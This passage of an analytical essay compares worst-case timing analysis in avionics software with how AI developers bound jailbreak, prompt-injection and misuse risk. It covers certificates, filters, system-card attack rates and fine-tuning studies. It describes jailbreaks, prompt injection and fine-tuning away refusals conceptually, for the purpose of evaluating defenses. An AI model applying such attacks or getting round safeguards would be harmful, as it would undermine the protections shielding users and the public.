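Cullen and colleagues point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the current label is right. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would therefore get a certificate for every image. If an attacker has already altered an image, the certificate may be for the wrong label.

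Rounding can also make a certificate false, because many proofs treat the network's numbers as exact when computers round them. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program whose proof assumed exact arithmetic. Assuming this is the same kind of mistake as treating an 8-bit loop counter as an ordinary mathematical number. The paper's own method accounts for rounding and still proves almost as much on most of the networks tested. In 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are much larger, it proves nothing useful.

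### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks used in that year's round of an annual contest for verification tools. The image classifiers in the main track for two standard datasets had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. The largest network, VGG16, was in a secondary track and had 138 million. Some of its tasks let the attacker change a single pixel and others all 150,528 input values, so its inclusion doesn't mean that the tools can handle every question about a network of that size.

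Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to prove bounds for. The contest included two transformers that classify images, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The proposers had deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced one of the standard components. Llama 2-7B, a small language model, has about 90,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two.

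A network's design matters as well as its size, because researchers can build a network so that its bounds are easy to compute. They use the Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how fast the output can change. If the input moves by a distance *d*, each score moves by at most *Ld*, so the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2*Ld*. A top score that leads by *m* therefore stays highest if the input moves by less than *m*/(2*L*). A single run of the network gives *m*, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation once *L* is known.

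Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid *L*, but usually one that is far too large. In the toy network, the step from *x* to the pair (*x*, −*x*) stretches distances by √2, and the final addition can stretch them by √2 again. The product is 2, but the true constant is 1, because the absolute value never changes faster than its input. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each would give 1,024. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building every layer so that its constant is at most 1, and provides certificates for image classifiers with one to two billion parameters.

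That is as large as some language models, but the method does not carry over directly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) states that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention layers, has a Lipschitz constant. Ordinary language models depend on attention layers, which let each word in a text affect how the network processes the others. Researchers could design replacements, but a small Lipschitz constant would still show only that nearby inputs get similar outputs.

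### What certificates for language models cover

The best-known certificate for language models applies to a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter that labels a prompt harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the original prompt and on every version produced by a permitted deletion of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

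Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is then the harmful request on its own. If the filter flags that request, the procedure always rejects the disguised prompt, whatever tokens were added. The proof doesn't require searching for bad additions or assuming anything about how the attacker chose them.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-token prompt and up to 20 added tokens, the procedure needs 21 checks if the additions come at the end, 1,811 if they form one block anywhere, and more than 10²⁰ if they may be scattered through the prompt. More checks also cause more false alarms. For example, "How do I kill a process that has stopped responding?" is an innocent question about computers, but a filter may object to the shortened version "How do I kill a".

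The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in their plain form. Testers have to measure how often that happens on a sample of requests, so even this proof depends on a measurement. The guarantee also doesn't cover longer additions, paraphrases, translations, or tasks that the attacker divides into harmless-looking requests. It applies only to which prompts reach the model, not to how the model responds to them. Other methods give statistical guarantees about how often something happens across a distribution of conversations, not about every input.

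### Three obstacles to a bound on harm

The first obstacle is that nobody has a formal definition of harm. A proof about running time gives a number of cycles, which an engineer can compare with the deadline. Some neural networks have similarly clear requirements. One in VNN-COMP estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last, and its estimate must fall within a specified range when the sensor readings are within specified ranges. But nobody can write down the set of all texts that would help someone build a weapon. Whether a text helps depends on what the reader already knows and what else the reader can get. In the Trajectory Labs tests, each request was permitted on its own, yet some sessions ended in a working exploit.

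A developer could define harm as whatever a classifier flags and try to prove that no prompt produces a flagged output. That claim can be stated mathematically, but a proof would rule out harm only as far as the classifier detects it. Nguyen and colleagues found that judges can differ widely over the same model.

The second obstacle is the set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Static timing analysis and interval methods can cover enormous sets without listing their members, but only because the members of each set behave alike in some way that matters to the proof. For example, images that differ by a few steps of brightness look the same to a person, so they should get the same label. Text has no measure of distance under which nearby inputs should always get the same output. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and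 a translation can preserve a request while changing every word. A certificate that the output stays the same for all prompts within three words of a given one would therefore forbid some changes that ought to happen, and would miss most of the rewordings an attacker would try.

The third obstacle is random sampling. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, however small, and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a harmful text is 300 tokens long and the model gives each of them a probability of at least one in a million. The probability of the whole text is then at least 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. An event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰ would never happen in practice, but it is still possible. The safest model and the most dangerous one can both in principle produce any text, so their literal worst case is the same.

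Developers can avoid this by always choosing the likeliest token, or by discarding tokens below some probability. They can also change the claim to say that, for every prompt, the chance of harm is below some *p*. Each of these makes the worst case meaningful again, but the first two obstacles remain, because someone still has to define harm and cover every prompt.

### A theorem about long prompts

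Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that for many models no such bound exists. They score behaviour from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊

Here *P*₋ is a badly behaved source with a weight *α* greater than zero, and *P*₊ is everything else. The theorem needs two more premises. First, the bad source's average score must be no higher than some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. Second, the sources must be distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence from the bad source raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by at least *β* on average, whatever came before. Under these premises, some prompt brings the model's average score down to *γ* or arbitrarily close to it. The required prompt length grows in proportion to log(1/*α*)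 and to 1/*β*.

The proof works like a detective who updates on evidence. A prompt made of sentences typical of the bad source makes it more likely, by the model's own probabilities, that the bad source is writing the text. After *n* such sentences, the odds are roughly

[*α*/(1 − *α*)] × e^(*βn*)

If *α* is one in a million and *β* is 1, the bad source becomes more likely than the other after 14 sentences, and its probability exceeds 99% after 19. Training that makes the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only about seven sentences to each count. This is why Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it is not safe against adversarial prompts.

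The theorem requires more than the third obstacle, although the paper's summary states the result for any behaviour with a non-zero probability. It assumes that the model contains a source that stays bad under every prompt, and a model can have a tiny chance of producing one bad sentence without containing such a source. Wolf and colleagues cite successful jailbreaks in which users get a model to adopt a malicious persona. These fit the theorem, but jailbreaks could also succeed for other reasons, so they are weak evidence that real models meet its premises. The theorem gives reason to doubt that training alone can provide a bound for prompts of any length, but it doesn't rule out bounds that rely on limiting prompt length or on a filter outside the model that rejects dangerous prompts.

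### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different target for the proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

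Dalrymple and colleagues argue that above some level of risk, AI developers should have to demonstrate safety with evidence that justifies high confidence. They reason that society already requires high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail. On this view, a report that testers found nothing worse would be insufficient for a powerful AI system, as it would be for a nuclear plant.

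In its strongest form, the proposal also avoids most of the difficulties with proofs about networks. Suppose an AI system suggests settings for a power grid. Each suggestion has to come with a proof that it keeps voltages and line loads within their limits, and a small, simple program checks the proof before the settings are applied. Nobody then needs to prove that the network always suggests safe settings. If an attacker manipulates the network into a dangerous suggestion, the check fails and the grid's settings don't change. The certificate for the two-step program worked the same way, since the check didn't depend on the solver being correct. The network can therefore be large and opaque, and it can even write the proofs.

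The main objection is that this moves the difficulty into the world model and the specification. Engineers have good equations for a power grid but none for how a conversation will affect a lonely user, or what a stranger will do with biological advice. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof about software covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have no obvious reason to play down what proofs can do. Processor models are sometimes wrong even though people designed the processor and wrote a manual for it. A capable AI system that searches for plans that pass the check could also end up favouring plans that exploit errors in the world model, so the errors would have an effect out of proportion to their number.

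Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty, and that a developer can restrict the system to actions whose effects people understand. This answer seems right for power grids, chip design and perhaps some laboratory equipment. But the restriction would rule out the open-ended assistant that most developers are selling. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that systems with guarantees could remain competitive with those without them, which is the hardest part of the case to believe for general-purpose models.

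### Cheaper proofs about ordinary software

One part of the proposal, proofs about software, has become much more realistic. These proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs with inputs under 64 megabytes, and rely on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

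These are proven bounds, and they cover far more inputs than anyone could test. They were possible because "does not crash" has an exact meaning and because programmers write code in parts whose purposes can be stated one at a time in a proof. Training produces a language model's parameters without any such statement of what each part is for. Someone could prove that the software running the model multiplies its matrices correctly and never reads the wrong memory, but the proof would apply equally to a model that refuses every dangerous request and one that answers them all, because both run on the same code.

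The code around a model is a better target for proof. It includes the programs that decide which files an AI agent may open, that ask a person for approval, and that stop the agent. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a recent case in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate part of the company's own agent software into formal mathematics, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. A competent engineer can probably decide that for a file-permission check in an afternoon, but it is still the first obstacle to proving anything about the model's answers.

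## The case for measured maxima with a safety margin

Most engineers who build real-time systems work without a proof. *A comprehensive survey of industry practice in real-time systems* (Akesson, Nasri and colleagues, 2021) reports that 67.4% of respondents use some form of measurement-based tool to estimate worst-case execution times, 33.7% use a static tool and 23.5% use both. About 44% therefore use measurement tools alone, and about 10% use static tools alone. Asked how they make sure that functions meet their deadlines, 61% of respondents said they run tests and check for overruns, which was the most common answer.

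These figures come from a small survey, which 120 people started between December 2019 and April 2020 and 97 finished. The researchers recruited respondents mainly through their own contacts, and over 80% of respondents follow or take part in academic research on real-time systems. Engineers with ties to research are probably more likely than others to have tried static analysis, so the rest of the industry may depend on measurement even more.

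The survey also suggests why measurement is often good enough. Three-quarters of the systems had some safety-critical part, but only 15% of respondents said that the most time-critical functions must never miss a deadline. Another 20% said that these functions could miss more than one deadline in a hundred without the system failing. Ian Broster of Rapita Systems, a company that sells measurement-based timing tools, argued in 2012 that a measured maximum plus a margin is perfectly adequate for most computer systems. If a phone's camera flash fires late, for example, the only harm is a dark photograph. It is harder to say whether the same evidence is adequate for a flight control system.

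### The customary 20%

The dominant practice, according to Cazorla, Abella and colleagues in *PROXIMA*, is to run the program many times, take the longest observed time (the high-water mark) and add a safety margin. They give 20% as an example of the margin and describe its purpose as "to compensate for the unknown". Rapita Systems added the same 20% in an avionics case study, "in line with industrial practice". Custom seems to be the main reason for choosing 20%.

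In the two-step program, adding 20% to the measured 90 cycles falls just short of the true worst case. A margin of 25% would have been enough. But if the slow branch of the first step took 200 cycles instead of 100, the worst case would be 210 and the engineers would need a margin of 133%. The tests with a working sensor would give the same results in both cases, so the engineers could not use them to choose the margin.

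There is some evidence that a 20% margin can be enough for well-tested programs. The proven bounds for the 12 Airbus tasks were roughly 15% above the worst observed times, so on average a 20% margin would have covered the true worst case. Airbus could establish this only because it had the bounds. An engineer could reasonably use the result to justify a similar margin for similar programs tested as thoroughly on the same chip, but it is weak evidence for other chips.

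Cazorla and colleagues consider the method workable for simple software on simple hardware, if engineers put substantial effort into triggering the worst conditions or something close to them. Engineers usually don't have time for this, and many reuse their functional test inputs, which check whether the program gives the right answer and may never make it run slowly. Other causes of delay are largely outside their control. Where data is stored in memory affects which items push each other out of the cache, and some processors take longer to multiply or divide certain numbers.

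Supporters can point out that underestimating one program's worst case rarely makes the whole system late. Graydon and Bate say developers rely on the worst cases of different programs not coinciding. If one program overruns its budget by 2 cycles while five others finish early, the system still meets its deadline, and tests of the complete system partly confirm this. Graydon and Bate partly accept the argument, but not where a failure would be catastrophic. The argument can fail because delays can have a common cause. If six programs read the same sensor, a sensor failure may put all six on their slow paths at once.

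### What aviation guidance requires of a measurement

Developers of aircraft software mostly follow the standard DO-178C or its predecessor, DO-178B, which calls for them to determine worst-case timing. A companion document allows them to do this by measurement, but only "if it can be demonstrated that the test provides WCET". According to Graydon and Bate, the standards don't explain how to demonstrate this, and it is unclear what evidence assessors accept. Their conversations with practitioners, assessors and toolmakers suggested that developers do use measurement, perhaps more often than static analysis.

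Read literally, the condition is nearly impossible to meet, because showing that a test reached the WCET requires knowing the WCET. Assessors presumably accept an argument that the tests were thorough enough instead.

*Safety Considerations for WCET Evaluation Methods in Avionic Equipment*, by Jean, Girbal and colleagues at the aerospace company Thales, explicitly adopts this weaker standard. It defines the WCET as a duration within which, "with an acceptable level of confidence", a program will have finished. A measured maximum with a margin can satisfy that definition, although it remains only an estimate of the WCET in the stricter sense. The paper also describes a better kind of margin, in which engineers add a separate penalty for each effect that the main analysis ignored, such as operating system interrupts or memory refreshes. They usually determine the size of each penalty by experiment,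 so another engineer can check it, unlike a flat 20% margin for everything unknown.

Jean and colleagues don't think any method removes the need for such judgments. Static analysis has its own risks, and they recommend using it alongside measurement, partly to point testers towards slow paths they would otherwise miss. They add that a system of the highest criticality has to tolerate at least one missed deadline anyway, because aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

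### Code coverage and hybrid measurement

Engineers can find the untested sensor failure with a coverage tool, which records the parts of a program that the tests have executed. In the two-step program, the tool would show that no test had taken either of the branches that run when *a* is true. The engineers would then simulate a failed sensor and record 110 cycles, so they would not need a margin.

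Covering every branch is much easier than covering every path, so hybrid methods combine measurements to spare engineers from running every path. Bünte, Zolda and colleagues describe three phases in *Improving the Confidence in Measurement-Based Timing Analysis*. A tool splits the program into fragments, engineers measure the longest time for each fragment on the real processor, and the tool combines these times according to the program's structure, much as path analysis does in a static tool. For the two-step program, a hybrid tool gives the same 180 or 110 cycles as static analysis, even if the engineers never ran the slowest path from beginning to end. Cazorla and colleagues report that such tools are widely accepted in avionics projects because they build on tests that developers already run.

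The result is still not a bound, because a fragment may take longer than it did in any test. Suppose a program has two optional steps that depend on separate conditions, *a* and *b*. The first step takes 50 cycles. The second takes 30, or 230 if the first has just removed data that the second needs from the cache. One test with only *a* true and another with only *b* true cover every branch, and a hybrid tool adds 50 and 30 to get a maximum of 80 cycles. But the program takes 280 cycles when both conditions are true.

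Bünte and colleagues examined how often ordinary coverage rules leave gaps like this. They ran four programs, including an elevator controller and an engine controller, on an Infineon processor with an instruction cache and branch prediction. For each coverage rule they generated ten sets of tests. They scored each set by its shortfall:

shortfall = sum over all fragments of (longest time in any set − longest time in this set)

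Test sets that satisfied the usual rules could still miss long execution times that other sets had found. One of these rules was modified condition/decision coverage, which aviation standards require for the most critical software. Rules that required tests to exercise pairs of fragments together, which would catch the example above, did better but still left some shortfall. Even a shortfall of zero would not prove that a set had found the worst case, because every set might have missed it. The researchers conclude that a rule guaranteed to reach the worst case would require a detailed model of the processor, and measurement is attractive mainly because it avoids the need for one.

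### The toolmakers' argument

Companies that sell measurement tools argue that if nobody can build an accurate model of a modern chip, an analysis based on a model is less trustworthy than a measurement on the chip itself. Christos Evripidou and Daniel Wright made this case for Rapita Systems in 2019. They write that some manufacturers don't understand all the behaviour of their own multicore processors, and that static analysis of some of these chips has given figures more than 200 times higher than measurement has.

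The first point is fair, and some supporters of static analysis also worry about processor models. The second is weaker than it looks, because the measured figure may be the one that is far from the true worst case. Rapita Systems concedes elsewhere that measurement "can't provably identify WCET". The company has a commercial interest in favouring measurement, as AbsInt does in favouring static analysis.

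### Interference between cores

On a multicore chip, programs on other cores are a major source of delay. Engineers measure it as a ratio:

slowdown = time with competing programs ÷ time alone

Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026) measured interference between cores on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer, in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*. They ran each test program 100 times alone and 100 times next to programs written to overload the shared cache or the memory. They also used a formal model of the board to list the places where cores could interfere. The list included even the caches that belong to a single core. On this chip, every item in a private cache must also be in the shared cache, so another core can remove the private copy by evicting the shared one.

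*Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) reports programs that ran up to 346 times slower next to a hostile program. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports slowdowns of up to 111 times even when the shared cache was divided between the cores. If the two-step program slowed down 346 times, its 90-cycle run would take 31,140 cycles, far more than a 20% margin would cover.

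The researchers wrote those hostile programs to cause as much delay as possible, and an aircraft computer should never run anything like them. But their results make a static figure 200 times the measured one look less absurd. Whether that figure is too pessimistic depends on what other programs may run on the chip.

Current aviation guidance therefore concentrates on controlling and testing what runs together. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), from the European aviation regulator EASA, asks developers to identify every channel through which programs on different cores could delay each other, and to verify their measures to limit the delay. Developers may determine a program's WCET separately if they show either that the platform keeps all programs within their own shares of time and resources, or that they have limited the interference that particular program suffers. Otherwise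 they should determine the WCET "by analysis" and confirm it by tests on the real chip, with all the software running in its final configuration.

EASA prefers these tests to simulations because interference depends on proprietary mechanisms inside the chip, which a simulation may not represent accurately. The guidance sets no percentage margin, and developers may propose another method that is equally safe. The American counterpart, the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), is also one acceptable means of compliance, not a law.

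EASA thus gives measurement a large but limited role. The tests confirm an analysis, and they cover a fixed set of programs that the developer already knows. AI developers who release a model to the public cannot fix in advance what users will type.

### What AI developers report

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests with automated attackers that converse with the model and change strategy in response to its answers. The tests measure what OpenAI calls the "worst-case defender success rate". For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI plots this rate against *n*, which shows how protection declines as attackers keep trying. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, so the model is less likely to have merely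 learned to resist the particular attacks in the test.

OpenAI concludes from these and other jailbreak tests that Astra is its "most robust frontier model to date". This claim needs no safety margin because it compares models on the same tests and does not give an upper limit on how badly Astra can fail. The tests covered only the model, without the filters OpenAI adds in its products, so the results probably understate how hard the complete system is to attack.

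Other figures in OpenAI's publications are averages, which do not describe the worst attack. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In tests of prompt injection through outside material, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

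Anthropic relies more on the severity of what testers found. In its September 2026 system cards, it states that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5. For Fable 5.1, the evidence includes the 74 hours of outside testing by Trajectory Labs. Anthropic words these statements as reports of what testers found.

The Opus 5.5 card also mentions a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks". The engineers add their 20% to a measured result, whereas Anthropic widened its margin by making its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, block more borderline material. This also blocks more harmless requests. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models.

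A wider margin of this kind can stop attacks that nobody has found yet, because it changes the system itself rather than just adding 20% to a test result. But the developer still has to find out how much harder the best attack has become, and can measure this only for attacks that testers know. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The improvement matters because that technique had led the US government to impose export controls on the model, but the percentage doesn't apply to any other technique.

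### OpenAI's study of worst-case misuse

OpenAI tried to measure a worst case more directly before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and train them further. An attacker can remove their refusals and run them without filters, and OpenAI can't withdraw them once people have copies. Testing the original models with clever prompts would therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker could do.

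In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as attackers. They used further training to make gpt-oss as capable as they could in two dangerous areas, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave it a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, practice exercises in breaking into computer systems. They then compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with other models on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities.

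The fine-tuned model scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance what was already available. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is one of the better examples of the measured-maximum approach. The researchers had more expertise and computing power than most attackers would have, and they tested the changes that attackers would actually make. The safety margin was the distance between the fine-tuned model and the "High" level. But "worst-case" in the title refers to the worst result that one team achieved with the training methods of 2025. Attackers can keep the model for years and try better methods, and nobody knows how much of the margin those methods could remove. The comparison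 with other open-weight models is more reliable. If better training would improve all of them by similar amounts, the release adds little to what attackers can do, even if every score in the study is too low.

OpenAI uses similar wording for its closed models. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, it writes that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". More reasoning removes one cause of low scores, but the result is still a high-water mark, because better prompts, tools or training could produce a higher score. For most safety tests, OpenAI uses the lowest reasoning settings because they represent the vast majority of use. That is a sensible way to measure typical behaviour but a poor basis for worst-case claims.

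### Where red-teaming enters a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. First, red-teamers try to get harmful help from an AI assistant despite its safeguards. The developer then uses their results to estimate how much effort it takes to get around them.

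This estimate goes into an "uplift model", a calculation of how much the assistant increases the risk of serious misuse. The more effort it takes to get past the safeguards, the more people give up or get too little help for it to matter. If the calculated risk is below a limit set in advance, the developer concludes that the safeguards are adequate. The developer repeats the calculation after release as new evidence about jailbreaks comes in.

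The approach makes clear what the red-team result is for, which few system cards do. It also allows anyone to calculate how much an error in that result matters. Take an invented case in which 1,000 people want to misuse the assistant, and half of those remaining give up for every ten hours of work:

number who persist = 1,000 × 2^(−hours/10)

If breaking the safeguards takes 40 hours, about 63 people persist. Reducing the estimate by 20%, to 32 hours, raises the number to about 109. If someone publishes a method that takes four hours, about 758 people persist, twelve times as many as at 40 hours.

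A 20% margin would cover small differences between red teams, but not a published jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues rely on the repeated calculation to account for new jailbreaks, so their safety case depends on how quickly the developer notices and responds to them. The initial red-team result only has to be accurate enough until the next update. This is easier to meet than a permanent worst-case claim, but harm done before the developer notices a jailbreak can't be undone.

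### Buffers below capability thresholds

Some developers have put a margin between their tests and the level of capability that worries them. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods). It designed the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of those capabilities.

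A model just short of the warning level needs six times the effective compute to reach the dangerous level. The next test comes after at most a fourfold increase, which leaves a safety margin of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 times.

Unlike the customary 20%, this buffer is sized to cover growth between tests. It does not cover the error when a test underestimates the model. If better prompting or tools would improve the model as much as a tenfold increase in compute, the model could already be past the dangerous level without the test detecting it. The calculation also assumes that capabilities grow fairly predictably with effective compute.

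Later policies used fewer fixed numbers. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its fixed sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next round. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training, with a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests. The 2025 revision dropped these figures but kept the general aim of a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

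Forecasts can draw on more evidence than a fixed factor, but it is harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has followed them. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Such a change alters the distance between a model's test results and the threshold even if the model stays the same.

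### What a 20% margin would mean for attack results

To choose a sound safety margin, engineers need to know how far the measured maximum might be below the true one. Airbus could compare its measured maxima with proven bounds. Other engineers can estimate an allowance with extreme value theory (EVT), the statistics of maxima, if their data meet its conditions. Adversarial testers have no comparable way to tell whether a 20% margin is generous or far too small.

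Sampling error alone can exceed that margin. In the earlier example of 15 successes in 50 requests, the measured attack success rate is 30% and the margin raises it to 36%, but the true rate could be about 44%. Changing the attack makes a much bigger difference. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested prompt injection in February 2026 against a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

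| Test | Result | With 20% margin | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step program, sensor working | 90 cycles | 108 cycles | 110 cycles with the sensor failed |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 17.8% | 21.4% | 78.6% by the 200th attempt |
| Llama 2-7B, one response per request | 0% | 0% | 50% with 100 responses |

The Llama result shows another problem with percentage margins, which add nothing to a measured rate of zero. The attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment also failed in all 200 attempts, so a 20% margin would not change the results developers most want to rely on. Adding 20 percentage points instead would turn every perfect result into a 20% failure rate, which is useless for comparing good safeguards. At the top of the scale, a 20% margin would raise a measured rate of 90% to 108%, which is impossible.

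Even a sensible margin on the rate would leave severity out, because it allows for more failures but not for worse ones.

Hours of effort suit a margin better in some respects, since they have no upper limit and relate directly to how much work an attacker must do. A cautious margin lowers the measured time, so a 20% margin turns 40 hours into 32. But people differ in skill by much more than 20%, and an attacker who reads about a working method may need only minutes. When testers fail, there is no measured time to reduce. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without finding a universal jailbreak, so its result shows only that this team needed more than 74 hours. Subtracting 20% to get 59 hours would not give the least time that any attacker needs.

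To collect the evidence that a margin requires, developers could record the highest attack success rate found in testing before each release and the highest that anyone confirmed over the following year, using the same judge and the same definition of harm. If the later rate was never more than three times the earlier one across 20 releases, developers would have some basis for applying a factor of three to the next release, as long as the model and its attackers were not too different from earlier ones.

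Such a record would currently be hard to compile from system cards. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change over time, so scores in different cards are generally not directly comparable. It has also retired some prompt-injection tests because recent models do too well on them. Both practices make sense for a company that wants to find new weaknesses, but they leave outsiders without a consistent series of errors for calculating a margin.

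## The case for statistical extrapolation in timing analysis

A flat 20% margin is the same for a program whose running time hardly varies and for one whose running time varies widely. In measurement-based probabilistic timing analysis, engineers instead calculate the margin from the variation. They run the program many times, fit a probability distribution to the longest times, and use it to find a time that a run should exceed only with some tiny probability, such as 10⁻⁹.

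The result explicitly allows for longer runs, so it is not a proven bound. In *Probabilistic Worst-Case Timing Analysis*, a survey by supporters of the approach, Cazorla, Kosmidis and colleagues (2019) argue that this is a small concession. They say that nobody designs a critical system on the assumption that its programs will never overrun, and that engineers already use probabilities for random hardware faults, such as those caused by particles from space.

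The probability of exceeding the time bound has to be tiny because programs run so often. If a program runs 100 times a second and each run has a 10⁻⁹ chance of exceeding the bound, it will do so about once in 116 days of operation. Cazorla and colleagues mention a cut-off of 10⁻¹⁵ per run, which at the same rate means about once in 300,000 years. No test campaign can last that long, so engineers have to extrapolate.

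### A theorem about maxima

They extrapolate with extreme value theory (EVT), which hydrologists use to estimate floods higher than any on record and which researchers have lately tried on language models. Its central theorem concerns the longest of *n* running times, *M*ₙ, when the times are independent and all come from the same distribution. Suppose that some choice of numbers *a*ₙ > 0 and *b*ₙ makes the rescaled maximum (*M*ₙ − *b*ₙ)/*a*ₙ settle down to a limiting distribution as *n* grows, and that this limit is not just a single fixed value. Then the limit belongs to one of three families, whatever distribution the times came from. One formula covers all three:

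P(maximum ≤ *x*) = exp(−[1 + *ξ*(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*))

The location *μ* sets roughly where the maxima lie, the scale *σ* how widely they scatter, and the shape *ξ* how quickly the tail falls off. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−(*x* − *μ*)/*σ*)), the Gumbel distribution. The table uses a location of 1,000 cycles and a scale of 20, and for simplicity applies the curve to single runs rather than maxima.

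| Family | Shape *ξ* | Tail | One run in 10³ exceeds | One run in 10⁹ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | −0.1 | Stops at 1,200 cycles | 1,100 | 1,175 |
| Gumbel | 0 | Shrinks exponentially, never stops | 1,138 | 1,414 |
| Fréchet | 0.1 | Shrinks slowly, never stops | 1,199 | 2,389 |

Under the Gumbel curve, a run has a small probability *p* of taking longer than about 1,000 + 20 × ln(1/*p*) cycles. When *p* is 10⁻⁹, the logarithm is about 20.7 and the time is about 1,414 cycles. Each further tenfold drop in *p* adds only about 46 cycles.

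The longest of 1,000 runs from this curve would typically be about 1,145 cycles, so the EVT figure lies 23% above the high-water mark. That margin would be 7% with a scale of 5 and 42% with a scale of 40. If the curve is right, a margin that varies with the scale is better than adding 20% to every high-water mark.

But the table also shows how much the estimates depend on the curve's shape. The Weibull and Fréchet curves differ by about 100 cycles at one run in a thousand, and by more than 1,200 at one in a billion. In a common variant of the method, engineers fit a related curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to all times above a high threshold. If they fit it to the longest 50 of 1,000 times, they can easily get the shape parameter wrong by 0.1. The original form of probabilistic timing analysis always used a Gumbel curve, which overestimates extreme times if the true tail has an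 upper limit and underestimates them if the tail shrinks slowly.

### Where running times differ from floods

An EVT estimate assumes that the measurements are independent and come from one distribution, and that the distribution of their maxima is close enough to the family the engineers fitted. Griffin and Burns warned in *Realism in Statistical Analysis of Worst Case Execution Times* (2010) that programs can break both assumptions.

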